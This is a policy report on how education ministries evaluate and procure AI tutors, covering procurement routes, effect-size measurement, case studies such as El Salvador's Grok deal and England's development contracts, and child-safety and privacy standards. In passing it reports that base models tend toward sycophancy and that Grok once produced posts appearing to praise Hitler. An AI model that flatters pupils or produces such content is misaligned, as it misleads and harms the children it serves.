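# What public education systems should demand before procuring AI tutors

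## What does a ministry buy when it buys an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to teach or coach a pupil in conversation. The pupil types or speaks a question, and the software replies with an explanation, a hint or another question. AI companies, education firms and charities now offer this software to ministries of education. Unlike a textbook or laptop, an AI tutor runs mostly on computers owned by companies the ministry may never have dealt with, and those companies can change it after the ministry has paid.

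### Adaptive exercises, tutors and tools for teachers

Suppliers put the label "AI" on products that work in quite different ways. Personalised adaptive learning (PAL) software sets a pupil an exercise, marks it, and uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to pick the next one, none of which requires a language model. *How is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026), a brief for the research partnership EdTech Hub, describes the use of PAL in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where pupils at over 1,000 schools practise maths on tablets in two 40-minute sessions a week. A 2022 UNICEF review cited in the brief found that 28 of 40 products in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) already used AI techniques such as expert systems and machine learning.

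A conversational tutor has no fixed path of exercises. Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana reach through WhatsApp, takes open-ended questions and replies in text. Teacher-support systems such as Tari, on trial in Rwanda, help teachers plan lessons and prepare materials and assessments. Many products combine these types. Khanmigo, from the American non-profit Khan Academy, coaches pupils and also drafts quizzes for their teachers, and PAL suppliers now often build a chatbot into their exercise software.

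The distinction matters because evidence for one product does not carry over to another. In *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a World Bank case study of India and Nigeria, Srinivasan and Twinomugisha (2025) found substantial research behind adaptive software but mostly small pilots behind tutors that use language models. More trials have appeared since, but a supplier can still cite the good record of adaptive exercises as evidence for a chatbot. Adam and Lester complain that many platforms advertise AI without explaining which part of the product uses it. Officials need to know which component contains the language model and whether the pupils in the supplier's study used it.

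### The path of one question

Suppose a twelve-year-old types into a school tablet, "Why is a half plus a third not two fifths?" The tablet does little more than send the message over the school's internet connection or a mobile network, sometimes through a messaging service such as WhatsApp.

The message arrives at the supplier's server, where the tutoring layer inserts it into a much longer text that the pupil never sees. This text typically includes instructions (the pupil is in grade 6, ask a guiding question before explaining, stay on mathematics), perhaps a page of the national curriculum, and the conversation so far. The base model usually keeps no memory of the pupil between messages, so the tutoring layer must resend the earlier conversation each time.

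The bundle then goes to the base model, a general-purpose language model in an AI company's data centre, which generates a reply piece by piece. A filter checks the question, the reply or both for things like sexual content or signs of self-harm, and blocks or replaces anything that fails. The reply goes back to the tablet, and the server logs the exchange. Over a school year, the log becomes a detailed record of what each child did not understand.

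| Layer | Usual owner or operator | What a ministry can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Ministry, school, donor or family | Almost everything |
| Connection | Telephone or internet company, plus any messaging service | The data plan |
| Tutoring layer | The supplier | Curriculum content and instructions, if the contract allows |
| Base model | An AI company | At most, which model the supplier rents |
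| Filter | The supplier, the AI company or both | The supplier's own settings |
| Log | The supplier stores it; the contract settles who owns it | Access, deletion and reuse, if the contract covers them |

Ownership varies from one arrangement to another. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, told Srinivasan and Twinomugisha that in its partnerships the state governments own the content, the data and the deployment in schools, while technology providers handle the algorithms. A state with those rights can keep its records when it changes partner. Other Indian states have put data clauses of varying strength in their contracts. EkStep also builds language models of only 40 to 50 megabytes for narrow tasks such as checking reading fluency. These run on a basic device without connecting to a data centre, so nobody has to rent a base model.

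Most suppliers rent the underlying language model, because training one costs far more than an education company can spend. Rori and Tari run on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Khanmigo uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so a ministry that signs with Khan Academy also depends on two companies with which it may have no contract. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha use the word "wrappers" for the many products that add an interface and little teaching to somebody else's model. They exempt Khanmigo, which they say is aligned with the curriculum, tracks progress and uses prompts that hold back the answer. The supplier makes the tutoring layer, and if that layer adds little, a general chatbot with some guidance for teachers may work as well for less money. Several Nigerian developers also told the same researchers that they relied on free computing credits from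 companies such as Google and Microsoft, and did not know how they would pay once the credits ran out.

Unlike a printed textbook, an AI tutor can change without any action by the buyer, because the ministry is renting it. The AI company can replace the base model, and the supplier can rewrite the standing instructions overnight. Google replaced the base model partway through a trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that pupils worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and, after an update on 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. A newer model will often be better overall, but it may behave differently on a point that the ministry had checked, such as how soon it gives away an answer.

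### How a public purchase runs

Public procurement, or government buying under published rules, follows much the same order in most countries. In its guide for beginners, the World Bank (2023), which regulates what governments buy with its loans, divides the process into seven steps, from strategy to contract management. For an AI tutor, the steps are roughly as follows.

Officials first decide which pupils and which subject the tutor is for, and identify what those pupils cannot do at present. They turn this into requirements and separate the mandatory ones from the desirable ones. The World Bank's *Knowledge Pack* (2022) on buying education technology warns that a bid should be rejected if it misses a single mandatory requirement, and that perfect bids are rare. A ministry that makes too many requirements mandatory may therefore have to reject every bid.

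The ministry then publishes a tender, a public invitation to bid. Its eligibility rules usually require sound finances and earlier contracts, and sometimes a deposit that the bidder forfeits if it withdraws. These rules keep out firms that could not deliver, but also start-ups. To let start-ups compete, Srinivasan and Twinomugisha would lower the deposits and accept pilot results in place of past government contracts.

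A committee scores the remaining bids on price and on what the World Bank calls rated criteria, which are non-price factors such as quality and risk. If quality carries 60 points of 100 and price 40, a more expensive tutor can win. Before signing, the ministry announces its choice and, under the World Bank's *Procurement for Borrowers*, waits through a standstill period in which losing bidders can complain. The contract sets out what the supplier must provide, when the ministry pays, and the terms on which either side can end it.

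The next stage is acceptance, when the buyer checks that the product does what the contract promises, ideally before paying. The *Knowledge Pack* compares this to test-driving a car. At the end of the term, the ministry renews the contract, opens a new tender or stops. The pack advises officials to consider that decision when they write the first requirements, so that they don't get locked in to the first supplier.

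This order suits goods that arrive finished, such as desks. An AI tutor is a subscription to a service that keeps changing, so a single acceptance test covers only the version that existed that day. Checks after signature therefore matter more than usual, yet they are the step governments can most easily skip. Vidal, in an OECD chapter on buying education software, describes committee scoring as typical practice and contract monitoring as something that may follow.

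### How researchers measure a learning gain

A before-and-after comparison can't show how much a product helped, because pupils learn something in a school year whatever software they use, and schools that volunteer for a new product may be better run than the rest. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) separates the product's effect from these factors by choosing at random which pupils, classes or schools get the product and using the others as a control group. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in scores comes from the product or from anything else the researchers gave to only one group. In a Nigerian trial of Microsoft's Copilot, for example, the pupils with the software attended an extra after-school class and the control group had none. Adam and Lester point out that nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the software and how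 much from the extra hours.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert the gain into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

SD effect = (average score with the product − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

If scores on a 100-mark test have a standard deviation (SD) of 15, and the tutored group averages 3.9 marks more, the effect is 3.9 ÷ 15 = 0.26 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The Sierra Leone trial found an effect of about this size, 0.258 SD. The median effect on learning among randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries is 0.10 SD, according to Evans and Yuan's *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*

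The figure of 0.258 is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over all pupils in the classes assigned the tutor, however much they used it. About 69 per cent of those pupils completed the twelve hours the researchers had asked for, and the estimated effect of doing so was higher, at 0.38 SD. A supplier may prefer to advertise the higher figure, but a ministry should plan on the lower one because it pays for every pupil. Low usage is also a risk, since Google and Fab AI acknowledge that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent. At that rate, a tutor with an effect of 0.38 SD on its users would raise the average across all pupils by about 0.02 SD.

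Chance also affects the result of any trial. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In Sierra Leone it ran from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, which would move the middle pupil to somewhere between the 51st and 69th percentiles. This is decent evidence that pupils gained, but only weak evidence of how much. The interval is wide partly because researchers randomly assigned 48 whole classrooms rather than individual pupils. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so the 1,763 pupils provide much less information than they would if each had been assigned separately.

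The SD also has a weakness, because the result depends on the spread of scores as well as on what children learned. When most children score zero on a reading test, the spread is narrow, so a tiny improvement looks large. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* compares a Nigerian reading programme that had an effect of 0.42 SD with a Colombian one that had an effect of 0.17 SD. The Nigerian children gained a third of a word per minute, while the Colombian children gained five words. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) found that one extra word per minute could amount to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD across the literature on early reading. Only 23 per cent of papers reported the raw gain alongside the standardised one, but a buyer can ask for it.

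Suppliers and even researchers often convert effects into years of learning, because few people think in standard deviations. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* presents the Nigerian Copilot result, about 0.3 SD, as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. The conversion divides the effect by the amount pupils normally gain in a year, so a smaller assumed annual gain produces more years. Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, estimated that gain at 0.15 to 0.21 SD by comparing the reading scores of adults with more and less schooling in five countries. Dividing the Sierra Leone effect of 0.258 SD by those rates gives the "1.2 to 1.7 years" that Google and Fab AI quote, although the learners there were studying mathematics in grades 7 and 8.

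The result also depends on which conversion rate is used. Adam and Lester's brief equates 0.53 SD in Kenya with about seven months of progress, on a British scale, but equates a smaller effect, 0.43 SD in Andhra Pradesh, with 1.9 years. Perversely, the less a school system teaches in a normal year, the smaller the divisor and the more "years" any product appears to add. Evans and Yuan had a fair reason for trying the conversion, since 0.2 SD means nothing to a finance minister or a parent. But Evans also co-wrote the 2026 critique, which warns that such conversions move further away from what children can do. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) points to major flaws in the metric and offers alternatives, such as percentiles and the likelihood of scoring above a set mark.

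### Why LMIC ministries face the choice sharply

An estimated 70 per cent of ten-year-olds in developing countries cannot read and understand a simple text. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, especially in rural areas, and fewer than two thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school. A ministry in that position has more to gain from an effective tutor than a ministry in a rich country, where the alternative is usually a trained teacher, but it is also less able to afford spending money on a tutor that doesn't work.

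The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* reports that vendors and non-profits inundate governments with AI pitches while senior leaders press officials to keep up, often in countries with few suppliers to compare and little administrative capacity. People whom Srinivasan and Twinomugisha interviewed in India said they struggled to evaluate competing products and claims without standard frameworks. The *Knowledge Pack* describes clients who hear about solutions before they have identified their problem.

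Small technical staffs make this worse. *An innovative approach to the procurement of 'innovative' large scale educational technology*, a World Bank blog post, describes big vendors as de facto advisers to education ministries in many places, because their employees know the tools better than the officials in charge do. The knowledge gap can be especially wide in low-income countries, where the company hoping to win the contract may already have helped the ministry decide what it needs.

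## By what routes do governments acquire AI tutors?

A tender works best when several firms already sell roughly what the ministry wants, which is often not the case for AI tutors. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, sorts government purchases of AI into three situations, which it calls buy, build and stimulate. It advises governments to identify which one applies to them before they write criteria for screening bidders. A ministry that invites bids for a finished product when hardly any suppliers exist will probably waste the effort.

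### Buy, build and stimulate

When a ministry buys an AI tutor, the product already exists, so suppliers can often report how it performs. Someone may also have evaluated the base model, the product or its effect on pupils. Officials can try the tutor themselves and put the same questions to rival tutors.

When no AI tutor on sale meets its needs, a ministry can hire a firm to build one. Officials have no product to test when they sign the contract, so they have to judge the firm. The Center for Global Development points out that the usual checks work poorly here because they reward a long track record, which few firms have in such a young field. Bids are hard to compare even if the firm only assembles ready-made parts, since each bidder will propose a different combination. The ministry can get some of the missing information by paying in stages and testing each version before it pays for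 the next.

In the third situation, a tool is technically possible but nobody offers it, as may happen with a tutor in a language few people speak. A government can then promise a prize or a payment for a result and let firms decide whether to try. The Center for Global Development suggests combining the prize with a public set of tasks on which every entrant's system is scored by the same rules. Officials must then define a good tutor before they see one, and they pay little if nobody succeeds. England's Department for Education ran a related competition, with up to £1 million for as many as ten prototype contracts between October 2025 and June 2026. It excluded the purchase of any finished product.

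### Direct agreements and free offers

A fourth route is the direct agreement, in which a government and a company announce a partnership without competing bids. The company often charges nothing, at least at first. Procurement rules mostly govern spending, so a free offer may never come before a bid committee.

Several such agreements appeared in 2025. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) describes a Microsoft plan to give AI tools to over 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates and teach them to use the tools. In Kazakhstan, a financial services company announced a deal with OpenAI to give 165,000 educators ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. OpenAI also pledged to make ChatGPT available to teachers in government schools across India, and Microsoft offered free online lessons in AI skills to hundreds of thousands of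 students in Thailand. Most of these deals equip teachers or teach people about AI, but El Salvador agreed to a more ambitious plan to provide an AI tutor for every pupil in its public schools.

### El Salvador and xAI

On 11 December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years (xAI, 2025). More than a million pupils would get tutoring that followed the curriculum and adjusted to their pace. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

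xAI's announcement contains no price, no plan for measuring what pupils learn and no terms for their data, although it does promise that the joint work will generate new datasets. In a longer Spanish version, which appeared as Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, the partners undertake to create frameworks for governance, audit and safety. In other words, they would write the rules after making the deal. Whether El Salvador pays anything for Grok is unclear. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in an interview that the country had put Grok in its schools for free, according to Martínez (2026), in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*. That is an investor's remark and not a contract term.

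The first objection was to Grok itself. Earlier in 2025, xAI had taken down posts in which the chatbot appeared to praise Hitler, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Critics in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* raised the same history. A newer version of Grok may well behave better, but the announcement named no test that it had to pass before children used it.

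Data protection is also a concern. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) recounts complaints from 2021 that Chivo Wallet, a government-backed app, used personal data without authorisation. Hackers also broke into El Salvador's government institutions several times in 2024. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF, whom Singer quotes, compares the wider rush to AI with One Laptop per Child, an earlier campaign to put computers in schools. Researchers who studied hundreds of schools in Peru found that the laptops improved neither cognitive skills nor academic results.

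El Salvador's government and xAI reply that a poor country would lose too much by waiting. xAI says children in remote villages would get the same tutor as those in the capital, and Bukele says that bold policy lets a nation "leapfrog directly to the top". Stacy Herbert, director of the country's National Bitcoin Office, calls El Salvador "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasts it with countries that put up regulatory barriers.

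The rollout has been more gradual than the announcement suggested. The wider school reform began with ten schools in 2024 and then expanded to a pilot in 171, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). In September 2026 Bukele announced that it had reached more than 1,000 schools and would reach every school within 18 months, as Minero reported in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). That deadline falls around March 2028, a few months after xAI's original two years run out. By October the programme was aiming to reach about 500,000 pupils, half the number xAI had announced.

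Bukele also presented test results from 1,198 pupils at the 171 schools, who had taken PISA for Schools in June. This test lets individual schools compare their results with those from the OECD's international PISA test. The pupils' scores were comparable with the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden.

These results provide very little evidence about Grok. Two days later Bukele answered his critics in a series of posts, summarised in Carranza's *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (2026). He acknowledged that the pilot schools were not a representative sample, because they had adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. He also said that the results could not be credited to AI tutors alone, because the pilot included teacher training and other support. Grok was not the only AI tool either, and *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors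 to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) names two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The pilot had also begun before xAI announced its agreement, so pupils probably used Grok for only part of it.

The size of the gap is another reason for caution. El Salvador's national averages in PISA 2025 ranged from 346 to 385 points across the three subjects (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results*, 2026), while Germany and Sweden averaged roughly 475 to 495 in 2022. The pilot pupils were therefore ahead of the country by roughly 100 points, or one standard deviation on PISA's scale. That is about four times the effect that Google and Fab AI measured in Sierra Leone. The choice of schools and pupils almost certainly explains much of the difference. The government could still measure the programme's contribution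 by drawing lots to decide which of the remaining schools join first.

In March the World Bank (2026) approved a US$501 million loan for a broader programme of digital schooling in El Salvador, which the Legislative Assembly ratified with 56 votes, Dinero reported. The Bank will pay out the loan as the country makes progress on learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. If pupils don't learn more, it can withhold money from the government. The government has published no comparable right against xAI.

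### England's development contracts

England had a similar ambition but put several steps between the announcement and any purchase. In a January 2026 press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, UK ministers promised schools the tools by the end of 2027, after trials in secondary schools. They invited bids in April. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each, for a total of up to £2.4 million. The tutors are for pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15, and cover English, mathematics, science and foreign languages. Every bidder had to explain how its product would help disadvantaged pupils.

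The scheme combines building AI tutors with stimulating a market for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is spending this money on research and development, and would buy finished tools for general use through a separate procurement, according to its contract record, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. It judged the tutors on sale to be few, narrow in scope and short of evidence. The firms keep the rights to their prototypes, while the department owns the quality standard that the firms help to design. DSIT will publish the standard and the programme's main findings in an online "reading room", so that firms outside the programme can compete later without repeating the research.

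Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported in late June that six British companies had been selected, but the government's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, puts the number at eight.

Each firm works with partner schools to revise its product, and teachers supervise the early tests. The government plans to follow this with school trials that measure the effect on learning, including for disadvantaged pupils. Products must meet the education department's safety standards, and firms may not train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission. The government also wants base models to pass new national benchmarks before any trial. In mid-2026 those benchmarks were still at an early stage, although school testing was due to start that summer.

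Professional tutors were unhappy that nobody had consulted them. They feared that the tools would lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). In April, *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* (Kenney) had already reported a teaching union's warning that the technology was no "magic bullet". Ministers can answer that teachers help design the tools and supervise the tests. This answer is good for lessons but weaker for homework, because the programme is also exploring use outside the classroom, where a pupil may be alone with the software.

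### Smaller programmes in Peru and Mauritius

Peru, where only 13 per cent of secondary pupils reach the expected level in mathematics, got its tutor through a development programme. Since March 2026 the World Bank has offered an AI mathematics tutor and an AI career coach to about 4,500 final-year pupils at 85 public schools in Lima. Its partners include the education firm uDocz, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Bank says it doesn't yet know whether pupils learn more, and a randomised trial in Peru is now comparing ways to design tutors so that skills last. Because the programme is small, little would be lost if the results were disappointing, and the ministry could decline to expand it.

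Mauritius is acting through its national telephone company, Mauritius Telecom. Defi Media's *Plateforme nationale d'apprentissage* reports that the 2026–27 budget sets aside 25 million rupees, roughly half a million US dollars, for a national platform for learning about AI and for training teachers and other professionals. Mauritius Telecom and the education ministry also plan a tutor that follows the national curriculum and runs in a closed environment, with free access through the company. Training for 8,000 secondary teachers was due to begin in mid-October. Once a ministry has scheduled training, it will find it awkward to reject the product, even if the contract allows it to.

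### When could the government still have refused?

Any government can in principle cancel a programme, but doing so gets harder once a president has promised the tutor to every school or teachers have rebuilt their lessons around it. A fair way to compare the routes is to find the last point at which officials could easily have refused, and ask what they could have known by then.

| Route or case | Last cheap moment to refuse | Information available by then |
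|---|---|---|
| Buying a finished tutor | Before signature, or at acceptance | Trial results, the ministry's own tests, rival bids |
| Hiring a firm to build one | Before signature, then before each staged payment | The firm's record at first, working versions later |
| England | Before the separate purchase of any tool | School trials, benchmark results, a published standard |
| Peru | Before expanding beyond the pilot schools | Experience in 85 schools, and trial results if officials wait for them |
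| Mauritius | Before budgeting the money and scheduling the training | The plan and its promised safeguards |
| El Salvador | Before the announcement of December 2025 | Grok's general record and early experience with digital tutoring, but no published trial of Grok as a tutor |

England's approach is the best of those compared here, although ministers weakened their position by announcing a date and a number of pupils before the trials. If the results are poor in 2027, they will have to disappoint people publicly. El Salvador committed itself with the least information. It still has some room to change course, since about four fifths of its schools had yet to join in September 2026, but Bukele has already told all of them that they will join.

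### Speed against competition

Slow procurement disadvantages pupils. An English pupil who was in Year 10 when ministers announced the programme will have finished Year 11 before the tools are due. Singer cites a poll in which more than 90 per cent of Estonian high school pupils were already using chatbots for schoolwork, so pupils without an official tutor may use an unsupervised one that simply does the homework. A ministry that spends two years on a tender may also end up with specifications for an outdated product.

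Competing bids give a ministry information it can't get from one supplier. They show what similar tutors cost, and they push firms to put promises about data, testing and support in writing while the ministry can still choose another supplier. With a free offer, officials may learn the real price only when the free period ends. But a small country that attracts a single bid will learn little from holding a competition.

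Estonia and Iceland work directly with AI companies while keeping some control. Before Estonia's national programme began, researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to adapt its Estonian-language service for schools, so that it would reply to pupils with questions instead of direct answers. In Iceland, several hundred teachers are testing Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, but pupils use neither for now. University researchers will study the results.

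On balance, the argument for speed supports starting a pilot quickly much more than it supports promising every school a tutor at the outset, because a pilot can reach its first pupils just as soon. Even a ministry with only one free offer can accept it for a fixed term in a limited number of schools, and decide in advance what result would lead it to decline the rest of the offer.

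## Which procurement frameworks for educational technology already exist?

Officials who want to set conditions for an AI tutor can take some of them from existing frameworks. Several Indian states have scored educational software against a common set of criteria, England's education department has listed the safety features it expects of AI products, and international bodies have written guidance for ministries. Most of this is voluntary until a buyer copies it into a tender, and some of it predates tutors that can hold a conversation.

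### EdTech Tulna in India

EdTech Tulna is an index for judging the quality of educational software. The Central Square Foundation, an Indian education non-profit, launched it in 2021 with the engineering institute IIT Bombay. IIT Madras, which now houses the index, says ten government purchases, worth about 17 billion rupees (roughly US$190 million) in total, have used it.

In Central Square Foundation's *EdTech Tulna* (2025), reviewers judge a product's design on three dimensions. For content, they check that lessons are accurate, clear and in line with national standards. For pedagogy, they consider matters such as practice questions, how the software adapts to the learner and what help it gives teachers and parents. For technology and design, they assess ease of use, accessibility and safety. The three dimensions contain ten clusters of three to five criteria each, so a full review involves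 between 30 and 50 judgements. Reviewers score each criterion using a checklist of features and a rubric. The Tulna team trains the state committees that do the scoring, whose members have included teachers.

States can choose whether to use the Tulna index. It binds bidders only when a state writes it into a tender, and the state's own committee then checks compliance. Haryana was the first state to include it in a tender, followed by Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Andhra Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh and Odisha. Nigeria's government has signed a memorandum to adapt the index.

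Tulna doesn't measure whether pupils learn. The foundation focused on design because it thinks a well-made product is worth testing in a later trial, and because design helps to explain why a product works. That is reasonable, but pupils may ignore a well-designed product or learn little from it. A high score is a good reason to trial software, but the trial is still necessary. *Shaping the discourse around quality EdTech in India* (Bhattacharya, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) examined the index through interviews and meeting notes, which can show how officials and researchers worked together but not what children gained.

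The criteria for AI products are unfinished. In October 2025 the Central Square Foundation said it was developing them with IIT Madras. It had sketched a fourth dimension for AI, giving the labelling of AI-generated content as its example, and had begun to work out which existing criteria apply when software generates, translates or transcribes. *Defining quality in EdTech*, a conference paper from March 2026, still described the extension as in progress, covering safety, bias and sound teaching. The gap matters because a language model writes a new explanation for every pupil. Reviewers can read a sample of an adaptive program's stored exercises and expect pupils to see the same ones, but with an AI tutor the committee would also have to test how it behaves.

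### How Haryana bought its software

In 2021 Haryana decided to give 500,000 pupils in grades 10 to 12 a tablet, up to 2 GB of free data a day, and personalised adaptive learning (PAL) software. *EdTech Tulna Drives Informed Decision-Making by Governments* (Goyal, Dhanani and Koushik, 2022) puts the cost at US$80 million. The paper was written for the Central Square Foundation, so it is a supporter's account, but it sets out the steps in useful detail.

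The state bought the tablets and the software separately, contrary to common practice. Devices are the most expensive part of such a programme, so they tend to determine the choice of supplier, and whoever wins the hardware contract may also supply software that nobody examined closely. Separate contracts also allowed a firm with good adaptive software to compete without having to deliver half a million tablets.

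Each software bidder then went through three evaluations:

1. A committee with members from the state and the private sector scored the product on "Haryana Tulna", a version adapted to the state's needs.
2. The state assessed the bidder as an organisation, including its past work with governments.
3. The bidder ran its software in government schools for four weeks, as a proof of concept. The state looked at how well set-up and delivery went, whether pupils and teachers engaged with the product, and what they thought of it.

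Haryana compared prices only among bidders whose combined score reached a minimum. This prevented a very cheap bid from making up for weak software, which can happen when a committee simply adds quality points to price points.

The process still has weaknesses that another ministry could fix. The minimum applied to the combined score, so a bidder with a long record in government could in principle offset poor results in the four-week classroom trial. A separate minimum for each stage would prevent this. Four weeks is long enough to find out whether software loads and whether teenagers open it, but too short to show much about learning. Goyal and colleagues don't report how many firms bid or whether pupils later learned more, so Haryana is a good model for choosing between products but doesn't show that the chosen product worked.

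### England's product safety standards

England's framework starts from the ways an AI product could harm a pupil. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for developers and for suppliers to schools and colleges. The department first published the standards in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The original sections cover a product's stated purpose and use cases, filtering, monitoring, security, data protection, intellectual property, testing and governance. Meeting some of the standards depends on the company that makes the base model, but the department holds the school's supplier responsible for them.

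Under the filtering clauses, a product should block harmful content throughout a conversation, since a pupil may reach a forbidden subject gradually. The filter should also recognise images, common misspellings and several languages, adjust to the pupil's age and needs, and work on a pupil's own phone when the pupil logs in through a school account. Suppliers should test new versions for safety before releasing them, which partly addresses the problem of a base model changing suddenly. However, the standards give schools no right to repeat those tests.

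When a pupil tries to reach harmful content, or writes something that suggests abuse or another danger, the product should alert a responsible adult. Each English school has a designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection. The supplier must get that person's contact details during set-up and confirm them before turning the product on. A ministry elsewhere could copy this small requirement almost word for word, provided that each school has somebody to name as the contact.

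Suppliers should explain in age-appropriate language what pupil data they collect and where they process it, and assess the risks throughout the product's life. They should not use personal data commercially, including to train models, without an appropriate lawful basis. The ban on training models on pupils' work without parental permission is more concrete, and is based on pupils' copyright in their work.

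The emotional clauses are meant to stop pupils from treating the tutor as a friend. The department wants products to avoid phrases such as "I think" and "You can trust me", and to avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, except in a short role-play such as language practice. It doesn't explain how person-like a name must be to count, and many tutors have names, including Rori. Products should remind pupils that AI cannot replace human relationships, and should not prolong a conversation when a pupil tries to leave. If a pupil repeatedly confides in the tutor or seems dependent on it, the safeguarding lead should be told.

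Products should also have default time limits. A product should first prompt the pupil to take a break, then end the session at a hard limit and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. The department doesn't specify the number of minutes, which is sensible because little is known about the right figure. The rule works better in class than at home, where a pupil who reaches the limit the night before an exam has no teacher to ask for more time.

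The same document covers withholding final answers and avoiding flattery, but its standards for showing that a product teaches anything are much weaker. Suppliers should not exaggerate and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", but the document sets no minimum effect and requires no particular type of study. A separate government-funded tool, the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Check* (2026), gives schools questions to ask about a product's features and research, but schools must judge the answers themselves.

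The standards are guidance, although they overlap with laws that bind suppliers, such as data protection law. In a written answer from April 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, a minister said the government was encouraging industry to comply and considering a consultation on a certification scheme. According to *Call for Submissions* by AIEOU, a group at Oxford, the department has since committed to that consultation. Schools have firmer duties. SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) explains that statutory guidance in force since 1 September 2026 requires them to review their filtering and monitoring every year, so a school is responsible for its filter even if someone else built it. The standards bind a supplier when a contract includes them, as the government's contracts to develop AI tutors do.

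Many products probably don't meet the standards yet. Davies suspected as much in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, the day after the January update. He pointed out that suppliers build on base models tuned towards quick answers and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), so meeting the standards can involve "swimming against the tide". He broadly welcomes the standards and wants pupils as well as officials to help decide when a tool is ready.

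### Watching pupils and protecting their privacy

Many of England's protections work only if the software monitors pupils closely. A product should record what each pupil types and how it replies, measure how long each pupil uses it, and track how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. It should detect signs of distress, such as references to depression or self-harm, a sudden rise in requests for help, and spikes in use at night. Teachers or safeguarding staff should receive reports on every learner's level and type of engagement. Yet the Department for Education also expects suppliers to store the minimum data necessary, restrict access to authorised staff, and use the information for no other purpose.

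Schools have a strong reason to monitor what pupils tell AI tutors. Some children will tell a chatbot about abuse or suicidal thoughts before they tell an adult, and a school that provided the chatbot can hardly ignore such a message. But finding these messages requires scanning all the others, and the system's log then covers children's moods and family troubles as well as their mistakes. Pupils who know this may stop confiding in the tutor, and perhaps stop admitting what they don't understand.

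The department tries to reconcile the two aims by separating patterns from content. Teachers should see how much personal information a pupil shares but not the information itself, and serious concerns should go to the safeguarding lead. This limits who reads the record without reducing how much is recorded, and even a flag for "high emotional engagement" beside a child's name reveals something private.

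False alarms are another problem. Suppose pupils hold 10,000 conversations in a week and ten of them contain a cause for concern. A detector that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest, will produce about 109 alerts, 100 of them false. An English school with a trained safeguarding lead may cope with its share, but in a district with one counsellor or none, the alerts could pile up unread. The English standards set no maximum error rate, and a detector tuned on English text may do worse in other languages.

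The Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body that promotes distance education, takes nearly the opposite approach in its *Sovereign Education-AI Reference Architecture* (2026), a template for ministries in poorer countries and small island states. A "privacy airlock" removes names and other identifiers from each message before the language model processes it. By default, pupils' free-text messages may not go to an outside cloud service, and nobody may collect them for monitoring without explicit authorisation and protection. The template also warns that deleting names may not be enough in a small school, where a grade and one unusual detail can identify a child.

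A ministry that followed the Commonwealth template strictly would learn little about a pupil in danger, while one that followed England's approach would hold sensitive records that it might not be able to secure. A workable compromise is to strip identifiers from messages before they leave the country, keep the link between message and child on a system the ministry controls, and delete ordinary conversations after a short fixed period. Officials can then limit alerts to a few serious categories and test the detector in local languages before relying on it. They should also decide who will answer alerts during school holidays.

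### Guidance for ministries and US states

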